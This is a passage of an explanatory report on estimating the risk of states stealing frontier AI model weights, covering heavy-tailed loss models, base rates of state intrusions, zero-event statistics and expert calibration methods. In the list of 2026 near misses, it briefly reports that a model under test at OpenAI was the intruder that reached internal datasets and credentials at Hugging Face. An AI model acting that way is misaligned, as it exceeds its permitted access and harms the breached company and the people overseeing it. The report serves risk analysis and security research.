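Readers can check any row for a given rate. At 0.16 compromises a year, half of which cost more than $1 billion, the chance of such a theft is 1 − exp(−0.16 × 0.5), or about 8%. The table averages that calculation over all the simulated rates. (A curve for the year's total would be slightly higher, because about 6% of simulated years contain two or more thefts.)

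The mean theft costs about $2.7 billion, so the expected loss is 0.33 × $2.7 billion, or nearly $900 million a year. But the developer loses nothing in 78% of the simulated years. A board told only this average might budget for it as a regular annual expense.

The curve combines chance with uncertainty about the rate. The 13% chance of a theft costing more than $1 billion is an average over rates that would separately give anything from 1% to 43%. Plotting separate curves for a low, middle and high rate shows this uncertainty more clearly than a single curve does.

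### Heavy tails

The lognormal distribution makes extremely large losses very rare. The Pareto distribution, which insurers often use for catastrophes, makes them far more likely. As Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, define it, the chance that a loss exceeds some size x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the mean loss is m × α / (α − 1).

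| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance of a loss over 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 × minimum | 3 × minimum | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 × minimum | 11 × minimum | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 × minimum | Infinite | 4% |

The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or below, even though every individual loss is finite. Losses ten times as large are then at most ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds at least as much to the mean as the one before. A simulated average therefore never settles, however many losses are simulated. With an exponent of 0.7, the average of a million simulated losses will typically be about 19 times the average of a thousand.

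A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so an analyst can cap the developer's loss and get a finite mean, but that mean depends on the cap. With an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $10 million, a cap of $10 billion gives a mean of about $240 million, and a cap of $100 billion gives about $500 million. Chen and colleagues warn that such corrections often give very different results depending on the method.

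The public's loss has no obvious cap, so the shape of the tail matters even more. Suppose two analysts agree that 5% of thefts do more than $10 billion of harm to the public. Beyond that point, one extends the lognormal range from the developer's example, and the other uses a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.1. The second analyst's estimate of the chance that a theft does at least $100 billion of harm will be about eight times the first's, and for $1 trillion it will be nearly 800 times. Data from ordinary thefts would not show which analyst was right.

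### What cyber loss data can contribute

Researchers who fit Pareto tails to data on cyber incidents keep finding exponents below 1. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost in each breach. Chen and colleagues cite later work that puts the exponent for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as for nuclear power accidents. Malavasi and colleagues studied financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and got estimates mostly below 0.5. For malicious data breaches, their median loss was $0.53 million and their mean was $25 million.

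*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. It measures size by the number of victims and reports an exponent of 1.74 for the probability density. The tail exponent, which the table above uses, is one lower, at 0.74, so incidents at least ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare. Mistaking 1.74 for the tail exponent would wrongly imply a finite mean.

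An analyst can't determine the exponent for weight theft from any of this. Henderson and colleagues left out incidents with a single victim, so the theft of one developer's weights would not have counted. Malavasi and colleagues collected 132,126 incidents from news reports, official notices and similar sources, but could use only 3,792, mainly because the rest had no loss figure. They also expect that many incidents are missing from their data because companies avoid reporting them. A state's secret theft of a model would be missing for the same reason, or would appear without a loss figure.

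The harm from weight theft also grows differently from the harm in these incidents. A breach gets worse as it exposes more records, and a flaw in popular software gets worse as it reaches more companies. A thief either has a usable copy of the weights or doesn't, and the harm then depends on what the model can do and who has it. There is no strong reason why that should produce an exponent of 0.7. The fits don't rule out thinner tails either, since a lognormal distribution fit the insurance data about as well as the Pareto did. The studies are a good reason to rerun a simulation with a heavy tail and see how much the results change, but they are a poor source for the exponent.

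### More runs, same ignorance

Running a simulation for longer reduces only the error from random draws. With 10,000 simulated years, the 22% chance of theft has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and with a million years it is about 0.04. If the analyst had assumed a median success rate of 16% instead of 8%, the estimate would have been 35%, and more runs would not show which median was right.

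The insurance study has the same limit. The largest incident in its data was the 2023 theft of files through the MOVEit file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues resampled their incidents 10,000 times to estimate how often to expect one 100 times as large. The average estimate was once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The spread is that wide because the data include so few incidents, and another million resamples would barely narrow it.

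*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine experts' ranges into estimates such as the chance that annual damage will exceed a given sum. A simulation only carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result, so if their ranges are too narrow, the result will be too narrow as well, although the paper suggests that the method allows high confidence in the final claims. Better evidence about the inputs does reduce the uncertainty. If the analyst in the worked example learned that the success rate was 8%, the 90% interval for the rate of theft would shrink from 0.02–1.1 a year to 0.04–0.64, and the remaining uncertainty would be about how often states attempt theft.

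## Base rates of state intrusion into technology firms

To estimate how often states steal model weights, an analyst can begin with how often they have stolen comparable things from comparable companies. This base rate is the number of events of a defined kind divided by the number of firm-years in which one could have happened. Six well-documented intrusions, all of which the companies or governments concerned have blamed on states or state-linked groups, are examples of events an analyst could count.

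| Disclosed | Company | What the intruders got | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Google | Intellectual property, reportedly including code for its password system | Not published |
| March 2011 | RSA | Information about its SecurID login tokens | RSA noticed during the attack, too late to stop the theft |
| December 2020 | SolarWinds | Control of software updates that up to 18,000 customers installed | About 15 months |
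| July 2023 | Microsoft | A key for forging logins, and the email of 22 organisations | At least six weeks for the email, unknown for the key |
| January 2024 | Microsoft | Senior staff's email, and later some source code | About seven weeks |
| October 2025 | F5 | Some source code and details of unfixed flaws in its products | At least a year, according to press reports |

In several of these cases the attackers used the company to reach other targets. RSA said in June 2011 that attackers had used what they stole from it against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Russia's foreign intelligence service used SolarWinds' updates to get into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, by the White House's count. Microsoft, one of those companies, said the intruders had viewed some of its source code.

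Outsiders discovered two of the six intrusions. The security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation while investigating a theft of its own tools. The US State Department spotted the 2023 Microsoft intrusion in detailed logs that it had paid extra for. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the Microsoft intrusion, reported in 2024 that the company still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the login key. Weight theft would be harder for outsiders to detect. Using a stolen login key eventually produces strange logins at other organisations, whereas a government can run stolen weights on its own servers, where customers would have no way to notice.

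### What to count, and among whom

The analyst has to choose the event, the group of firms and the period before looking at the victims. A group of Google, RSA, SolarWinds, Microsoft and F5 would have a very high rate of intrusion because the firms were chosen for having been breached. The analyst could instead use five of the largest American technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) from 2010 to 2025, for a total of 80 firm-years. Microsoft's losses through SolarWinds would then count as an event in 2020, and the other SolarWinds victims would fall outside the group, along with RSA and F5.

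| Event | Group and period | Events | Firm-years | Events per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state got in | Five companies, 2010–2025 | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| A state reached source code | Five companies, 2010–2025 | 3 | 80 | 4% |
| A state took one of the most protected assets | Five companies, 2010–2025 | 1 | 80 | 1% |
| A state got in | Five companies, 2020–2025 | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| A state got in | Microsoft, 2020–2025 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
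| A state got in | The other four, 2010–2025 | 1 | 64 | 2% |

All six rates come from the same four intrusions, and the highest is 40 times the lowest. The third row is the most similar to weight theft, but it is based on one event, the theft of Microsoft's key. With one event in 80 firm-years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.03% to 7%. An analyst who thought that Google guarded its password code as closely as Microsoft guarded its key would count two events and double the estimate.

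The base rate also depends on which attackers, events and targets are counted. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that American and British intelligence had tapped links between Google's data centres. The table leaves this out, and whether it belongs depends on whether a developer's own government and its allies count as attackers. Attempts also have to be counted separately from successful intrusions. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* describes a China-linked group that tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, with technology firms among the most affected. Counting each target as an intrusion would far outnumber everything in the table. Including a broader group of targets would add events that have little to do with AI developers. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reported that in August 2026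 the US traced break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA to a private Chinese company. These would raise a base rate for important American institutions but not one for technology firms.

The events are not independent either. When the Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings, its acting deputy chair said that the group behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion had links to the attacks on Google and RSA more than a decade earlier. If so, half the cases in the first table trace back to one set of attackers, and the rate depends heavily on what that group wants.

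### Incident datasets

Analysts who want more than a handful of cases can use public datasets. The Cyber Operations Tracker, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, lists publicly known operations since 2005 that observers attribute to states. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), run by a group of European research institutes, covers incidents since 2000 that have a political dimension, including some by non-state groups. The Cyentia Institute, an American research company, uses a commercial collection of many thousands of loss events to estimate how often companies of different sizes and industries suffer one.

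The CFR and EuRepoC lists record only incidents, so they omit companies that nobody attacked, and the analyst has to supply the number of firm-years to calculate a rate. Cyentia's studies include a denominator, but most of their events are crimes and accidents with a visible cost, and a quiet theft by an intelligence service may have no visible cost.

All three depend on public disclosure. F5 learned of its intrusion in August 2025 but, with the US Justice Department's permission, did not announce it until October, so it could not have appeared in any of them before then. The intruders had been inside for much longer. A list of state operations also omits an intrusion until someone attributes it to a state, which may never happen. RAND warns that any analysis based only on detected operations will systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen, because most such intruders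 remain undiscovered for years.

### The record of AI developers

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed one.

That record is clean only if it excludes leaks. In March 2023, a copy of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts these as one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Neither leak involved a break-in, but any government could then download the weights.

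Algorithmic secrets have a worse record than model weights. In early 2023, someone broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology and took details of its design, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April, and the public learned of the breach from *The New York Times* more than a year later. At Google, the engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year. A US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. The base rate for theft of secrets is therefore above zero, though it is debatable whether either case involved a material part of the developer's secrets.

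In 2026 there were several near misses:

- **Anthropic, April.** The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reported. In August it disclosed what may be the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them. Nobody took weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.
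- **Hugging Face, July.** An intruder reached internal datasets and credentials at the company, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder turned out to be a model that OpenAI was testing, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.
- **Fireworks AI, October.** Attackers twice broke into this company, which runs models for other businesses. For a few customers they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

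Fireworks is the hardest case to classify. A compromise requires a usable copy of the weights, and unfinished weights may not be usable. The company also runs other people's models and is not a frontier developer. Investigators blamed the first intrusion on a financially motivated criminal group. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) connects the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack and resell access to models, so the weights may not have been the main target. The case belongs in a count of any unauthorised access to unpublished weights, but not in a count of state thefts from frontier developers.

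Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October, and its first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. The company did not disclose the access to models until 9 November, so an analyst who updated a list of incidents on 1 November would have recorded no access to weights.

Some people infer far more from the near misses. After the April incident at Anthropic, a security specialist told Fortune (2026) that if "some random Discord online forum" could get access to Mythos, China already had it. That may be right about using the model. But using a model through a vendor's account is much easier than copying terabytes of weights, so the incident is weak evidence that anyone has the weights. (Copying a model's behaviour through large numbers of queries, the subject of NSA, CISA and FBI's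 *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is a different event again.)

### What zero thefts can tell us

A count of zero doesn't imply a rate of zero. Suppose an analyst follows five frontier developers for four years, which gives 20 firm-years, and finds no theft of weights by a state. By the earlier formula for a steady rate, the probability of seeing none is

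P(no thefts) = exp(−rate × 20).

The analyst then looks for the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is 3 / 20 = 0.15 thefts per firm-year, or 15% a year. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. At any higher rate, 20 quiet firm-years would be a coincidence of less than one in 20, so 15% is the 95% upper bound. (As a probability of at least one theft in a year, it is 14%.)

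The calculation assumes that the public would hear about every theft. If the public would hear about only one in five, the absence of reported thefts limits the rate of publicised thefts to 0.15 per firm-year and the rate of all thefts to five times that, or 0.75 per firm-year.

An upper bound is not a best estimate. To get one, the analyst can use Bayes' rule, which combines a prior distribution (what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the record) with the evidence. A common choice for someone who wants the prior to have little influence is the Jeffreys prior. For a rate of this kind, it is proportional to 1/√rate. After *k* thefts in *T* firm-years, the updated distribution is proportional to

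rate^(k − ½) × exp(−rate × T),

which has a mean of (k + ½) / T. With no thefts in 20 firm-years, the mean is 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, or one theft every 40 firm-years. If the public hears about only one theft in five, the 20 firm-years are worth only four, and the mean rises to 0.125.

| Share of thefts that become public | 95% upper bound, thefts per firm-year | Jeffreys mean, thefts per firm-year | Probability of a theft next year, using Jeffreys |
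|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 | 0.025 | 2% |
| One in two | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5% |
| One in five | 0.75 | 0.125 | 11% |
| One in 20 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 29% |

The estimate in the last row mostly reflects the prior. The prior matters a great deal even in the first row, where a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, gives a mean of 0.05 instead of 0.025. Both priors are standard, and the choice between them has this large an effect because the data contain no events.

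The count of 20 firm-years is also disputable. Years in which a developer published its best weights arguably shouldn't count, because thieves had little reason to steal them. If discovery usually takes two years, the last two of the four years provide almost no evidence, and the upper bound doubles to 0.30 even if every theft eventually becomes public. If the analyst counts the LLaMA leak as a theft, there is one event in 20 firm-years, and the bound rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

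Near misses offer another way to estimate the rate of theft. The break-in at OpenAI's forum and the contractors' unauthorised access at Anthropic make two incidents in 20 firm-years, or 0.1 per firm per year. If one in ten such incidents led to the theft of weights, the rate of theft would be 0.01 per firm per year. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because neither incident is known to have involved a state or an attempt to copy weights.

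### Counting from the attacker's side

Estimating how many operations states run avoids relying on victims to notice and report thefts. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report, based on leaked budget documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That figure covers one country in one year, and it may exclude operations that only steal files. The *Post* was describing "offensive" operations, which US policy defined as those that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or systems. The government classed simply copying a file as espionage, a separate category.

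The figure can still be used for a rough estimate. Suppose three states each run 231 operations a year, aim 1% of them at the weights of five frontier developers, spread evenly, and succeed 8% of the time, the rate for ordinary state operations in the earlier FAIR example. Each developer then faces 3 × 231 × 0.01 / 5 = 1.4 attempts a year, and the expected number of thefts is 1.4 × 0.08 = 0.11 per firm-year. That number rises to 0.55 if the states aim 5% of their operations at weights and falls to 0.011 if they aim 0.1%.

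Every figure except the 231 is invented, and the result depends mostly on the share of operations aimed at weights. A shortage of hackers is unlikely to limit that share. RAND notes that the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Three operations of 100 people each, the size that RAND associates with OC4, would occupy less than 0.2% of them. The share depends far more on a government's priorities, which can change in a week.

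A record without known thefts doesn't show what share of thefts becomes public. The chance of 20 firm-years without a known theft is 11% if the true rate is 0.11 thefts per firm-year and every theft becomes public, and it is also 11% if the true rate is 0.55 and one theft in five becomes public. The record constrains only the theft rate multiplied by the share of thefts that become public, so an analyst needs separate evidence about disclosure to choose between these two cases.

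The best evidence on disclosure still comes from RAND's national security experts, who said that well-resourced state attacks rarely become public. Taken literally, their statements suggest that well under one in five do. That share may be too low for AI developers, since some of those attacks were presumably against governments, which rarely announce their losses. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, and many reporters cover AI companies. But these pressures can lead to disclosure only once someone has detected the theft. One in five seems a reasonable central assumption, though the evidence for it is weak.

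### Whether past rates still apply

A base rate from 2010 to 2025 predicts the rate in 2027 only if attackers and defenders don't change much. According to The Washington Times (2026), the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies and argued that China is stealing AI technology it can't build fast enough itself. China-linked activity of all kinds rose 38% in 2025, according to CrowdStrike figures reported by eWeek.

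An analyst can build growth like this into the zero-event calculation. If the rate of theft rose by 38% each year, the earlier years carried less risk and so are weaker evidence about the present. Together, the four years carried as much risk as 1 + 1/1.38 + 1/1.38² + 1/1.38³ = 2.6 years at the latest year's rate. Five developers then provide 13 firm-years instead of 20, so the upper bound is 0.23 for the latest year and 0.31 for the next, even if every theft becomes public. However, CrowdStrike counts only the activity it detects, so its count could grow because its detection improves, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean more successful thefts.

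AI tools could change the rates faster than that. In a threat report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that attackers using AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. As a result, weaker attackers will likely make more attempts, though they probably have little chance of getting weights from a well-defended developer.

AI may also make state intrusions harder to detect. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected Chinese spies have run AI models inside cloud systems they had already breached, which reduces outside monitoring. If this became common, a year with few detected intrusions would be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

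Defenders have the same tools as attackers. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Fortune. Each fix stops all attackers from using that flaw, including any state that had already found it and kept it secret.

The earlier FAIR example, which had a 27% annual probability of theft, roughly shows how these changes might combine. If AI tripled the number of attempts by crime groups and changed nothing else, the probability would rise to 36%. If better defences also halved every attacker's success rate, it would fall to 20%. Anthropic's findings are consistent with an increase in attempts by crime groups, but the tripling is invented. State operations account for most of the risk in the example, and there is almost no recent public data on how often they target weights.

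## Asking experts for calibrated probabilities

Analysts who cannot count state operations can ask experts how many to expect and how many would succeed, a practice called expert elicitation. An expert's "5%" is useful only if the expert is calibrated, meaning that events given 5% happen about one time in 20. Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi reviewed 530 experts who had answered questions from their own fields, and about three-quarters failed a statistical test of calibration (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020).

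### Scoring a forecaster

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe, which is why the project behind *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) told its experts that it would use the Brier score to judge their forecasts of 166 geopolitical events.

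Suppose three people forecast the same ten events. One of the first five events happens, and four of the last five.

| Forecaster | Forecast for each of the first five | Forecast for each of the last five | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| C | 2% | 98% | 0.19 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. In B's case, half of the events given a 50% probability happened. A scores better because A's forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call this "refinement", and *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) shows how an expected score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. C separates the events as well as A but is overconfident.

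For quantities, such as the number of attempts per year, experts give 90% intervals and the analyst counts how many contain the true value. Ten intervals are a weak test because a calibrated expert has a 7% chance of capturing seven or fewer true values, while an expert whose intervals capture the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of capturing nine or more and appearing calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

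Ratings on RAND's five-point scale can't be tested, even weakly, because no outcome could show that a 3 should have been a 2.

### Telling 1% from 3%

Checking calibration takes far more forecasts when events are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 260 independent events, and the analyst suspects that the true rate is 3%. The analyst will reject the forecasts if six or more events happen. The chance of rejection is about 5% if the true rate is 1%, and about 80% if it is 3%. With fewer forecasts, the analyst would have to accept a higher chance of rejecting accurate forecasts or of passing inaccurate ones. At one forecast a year for each of five frontier developers, collecting 260 would take 52 years.

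The Brier score does little to distinguish accurate from inaccurate forecasters when thefts are rare. If the true rate is 3%, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0295 and one who always says 3% will average 0.0291, even though the second expects three times as many thefts.

Experts who are well calibrated on common events may still be poorly calibrated on rare ones, because a person can be reliable at 20% and 80% without ever having had to distinguish 1% from 3%. People also find rare cases hard to imagine. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts were asked about oesophageal cancer, which is uncommon in the Netherlands, and found it difficult or impossible to picture 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they also tended to space the marks to look neat.

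### Calibration training

Calibration is partly a skill that people can practise. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen teach it in their book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). The training works roughly as follows:

1. Trainees give 90% intervals for general-knowledge questions. Most discover that far fewer than nine in ten contain the answer.
2. For each interval, they imagine choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer lies inside the interval, and the other pays $1,000 if a spinner with a 90% chance of winning comes up. Anyone who prefers the spinner should widen the interval until the bets seem equally good.
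3. They assume that their answer is wrong and look for reasons.
4. They check each end separately, asking whether they are 95% sure that the truth lies above the lower end, and then whether they are 95% sure that it lies below the upper end.
5. They repeat the exercise with new questions until about nine intervals in ten contain the answer.

Hubbard reports that most trainees become well calibrated within about half a day. But they practice on general-knowledge questions and learn the answers within minutes, and nobody can give them the same practice with thefts by states. Training probably does help people's ranges for attempts and success rates better reflect their uncertainty, but it can't teach them anything new about foreign intelligence services.

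### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who prove good at judging their own uncertainty. The analyst mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

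The analyst then compares those shares, *p*, with the shares *s* that the expert actually achieved on *N* seed questions:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p).

T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. An information score is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

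In the following invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate how many of 100 ordinary state operations would succeed against a developer. The example leaves out the cutoff.

| Expert | Intervals containing the truth | Calibration score | Information score | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 81% | 5 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 18% | 20 |
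| C | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 40 |

The simple average is 22 successes in 100, and the weighted average is 8. Weights can be just as uneven on real panels. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions, and two of them, both surgical residents, received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the panel's estimates of 30-day mortality ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with Cooke's weights.

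### Do the weights beat a simple average?

In early results, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and scored the results with the formula that had produced the weights. A fair test has to use questions that were not used to set the weights.

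*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the dispute that followed. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Cooke's weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

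Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, which cuts the combined probability of tails to 32%, and the forecast is then tested on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise cuts the combined probability of heads to 32%.

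Later tests held back larger groups of questions. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and performance weights performed better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended this to 49 studies, and the weights performed better in 42. They also shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times to see whether the differences between experts were due to luck. If they were, about half of the real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than their typical shuffled version, but 42 of the 49 did.

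Performance weights therefore seem to work, at least by Cooke's own combined measure and mostly in studies by Cooke and co-authors. The gain comes from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on the held-back questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports a similar result from a World Health Organization elicitation, in which performance weights had the higher combined score in 62% of cases but equal weights were slightly better calibrated. An analyst who mainly fears overconfidence about weight theft could reasonably choose equal weights.

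Cooke's test can fail well-calibrated experts because it assumes that the seed questions are independent. Several questions may depend on the same surprise, such as an unexpected jump in oil prices, and a well-calibrated expert would then miss them all at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that in simulations the standard test failed up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

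### Delphi and IDEA

A Delphi study lets experts learn from one another. They give estimates and reasons privately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. The organiser may repeat this for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but people who dislike standing out may still move toward the group, so the estimates may converge without becoming more accurate.

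The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method with two rounds of estimates. Experts first research the question alone and give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss the evidence and any ambiguity in the wording, but don't have to agree. Afterwards they make new private estimates, which the organiser combines mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the discussion improves accuracy.

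How the organiser combines the experts' ranges matters as much as how the experts produce them. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

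### Elicitations on AI and cyberattacks

No published elicitation of this kind estimates the full probability of weight theft, but three studies have used similar methods on attacks that AI might assist. Two come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management.

In the first, published in March 2025, experts estimated the chance that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed in creating malware. They assumed the group had a language model, and were told the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts had 15 minutes for each of five tasks. They were given a baseline of 25% without AI, and estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that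 could solve the hardest tasks.

SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December 2025. The researchers built nine attack scenarios but put only one, ransomware against a small company, to a full human panel. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, led a workshop between rounds. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability per factor, each expert made up to 50 estimates and gave a range and a reason for each one. To save time, the researchers left out factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%.

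The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The gap is partly explained by the fact that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. For weight theft, this suggests that experts will disagree more about how often states will try than about how likely each attempt is to succeed.

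The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One person gave an estimate three times lower than the supplied baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. These checks can reveal inconsistency, but they don't measure calibration, because nobody knows the right answers.

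To gather estimates at scale, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another and were less uncertain about the total risk. The human experts' estimates of the increase in risk from AI were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated ones. The simulated experts are hardly independent, since one model produced all their answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

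Overly narrow ranges can even reverse a result. For espionage by OC5 attackers, the scenario most like weight theft, the study relied on simulated experts, whose estimates implied that current AI would reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues attribute the result partly to the ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than the lopsided baseline, because cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its mean even if nothing else changes. They advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

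Cooke's method is one way to screen such panels. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to groups of language models and found that it helped most when some of the models were unreliable. The seed questions would need answers that the models had not seen in training.

The third study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It surveyed 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts in mid-2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts around the end of the year. Respondents considered a future in which freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful exploits that a destructive worm needs. Under that assumption, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage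 in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage rose two- to fivefold.

Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about some of its parts, including how willing states would be to launch such worms. They had no chance to discuss their answers, and most of the questions were hypothetical, so nobody will ever be able to check most of the answers against real outcomes. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

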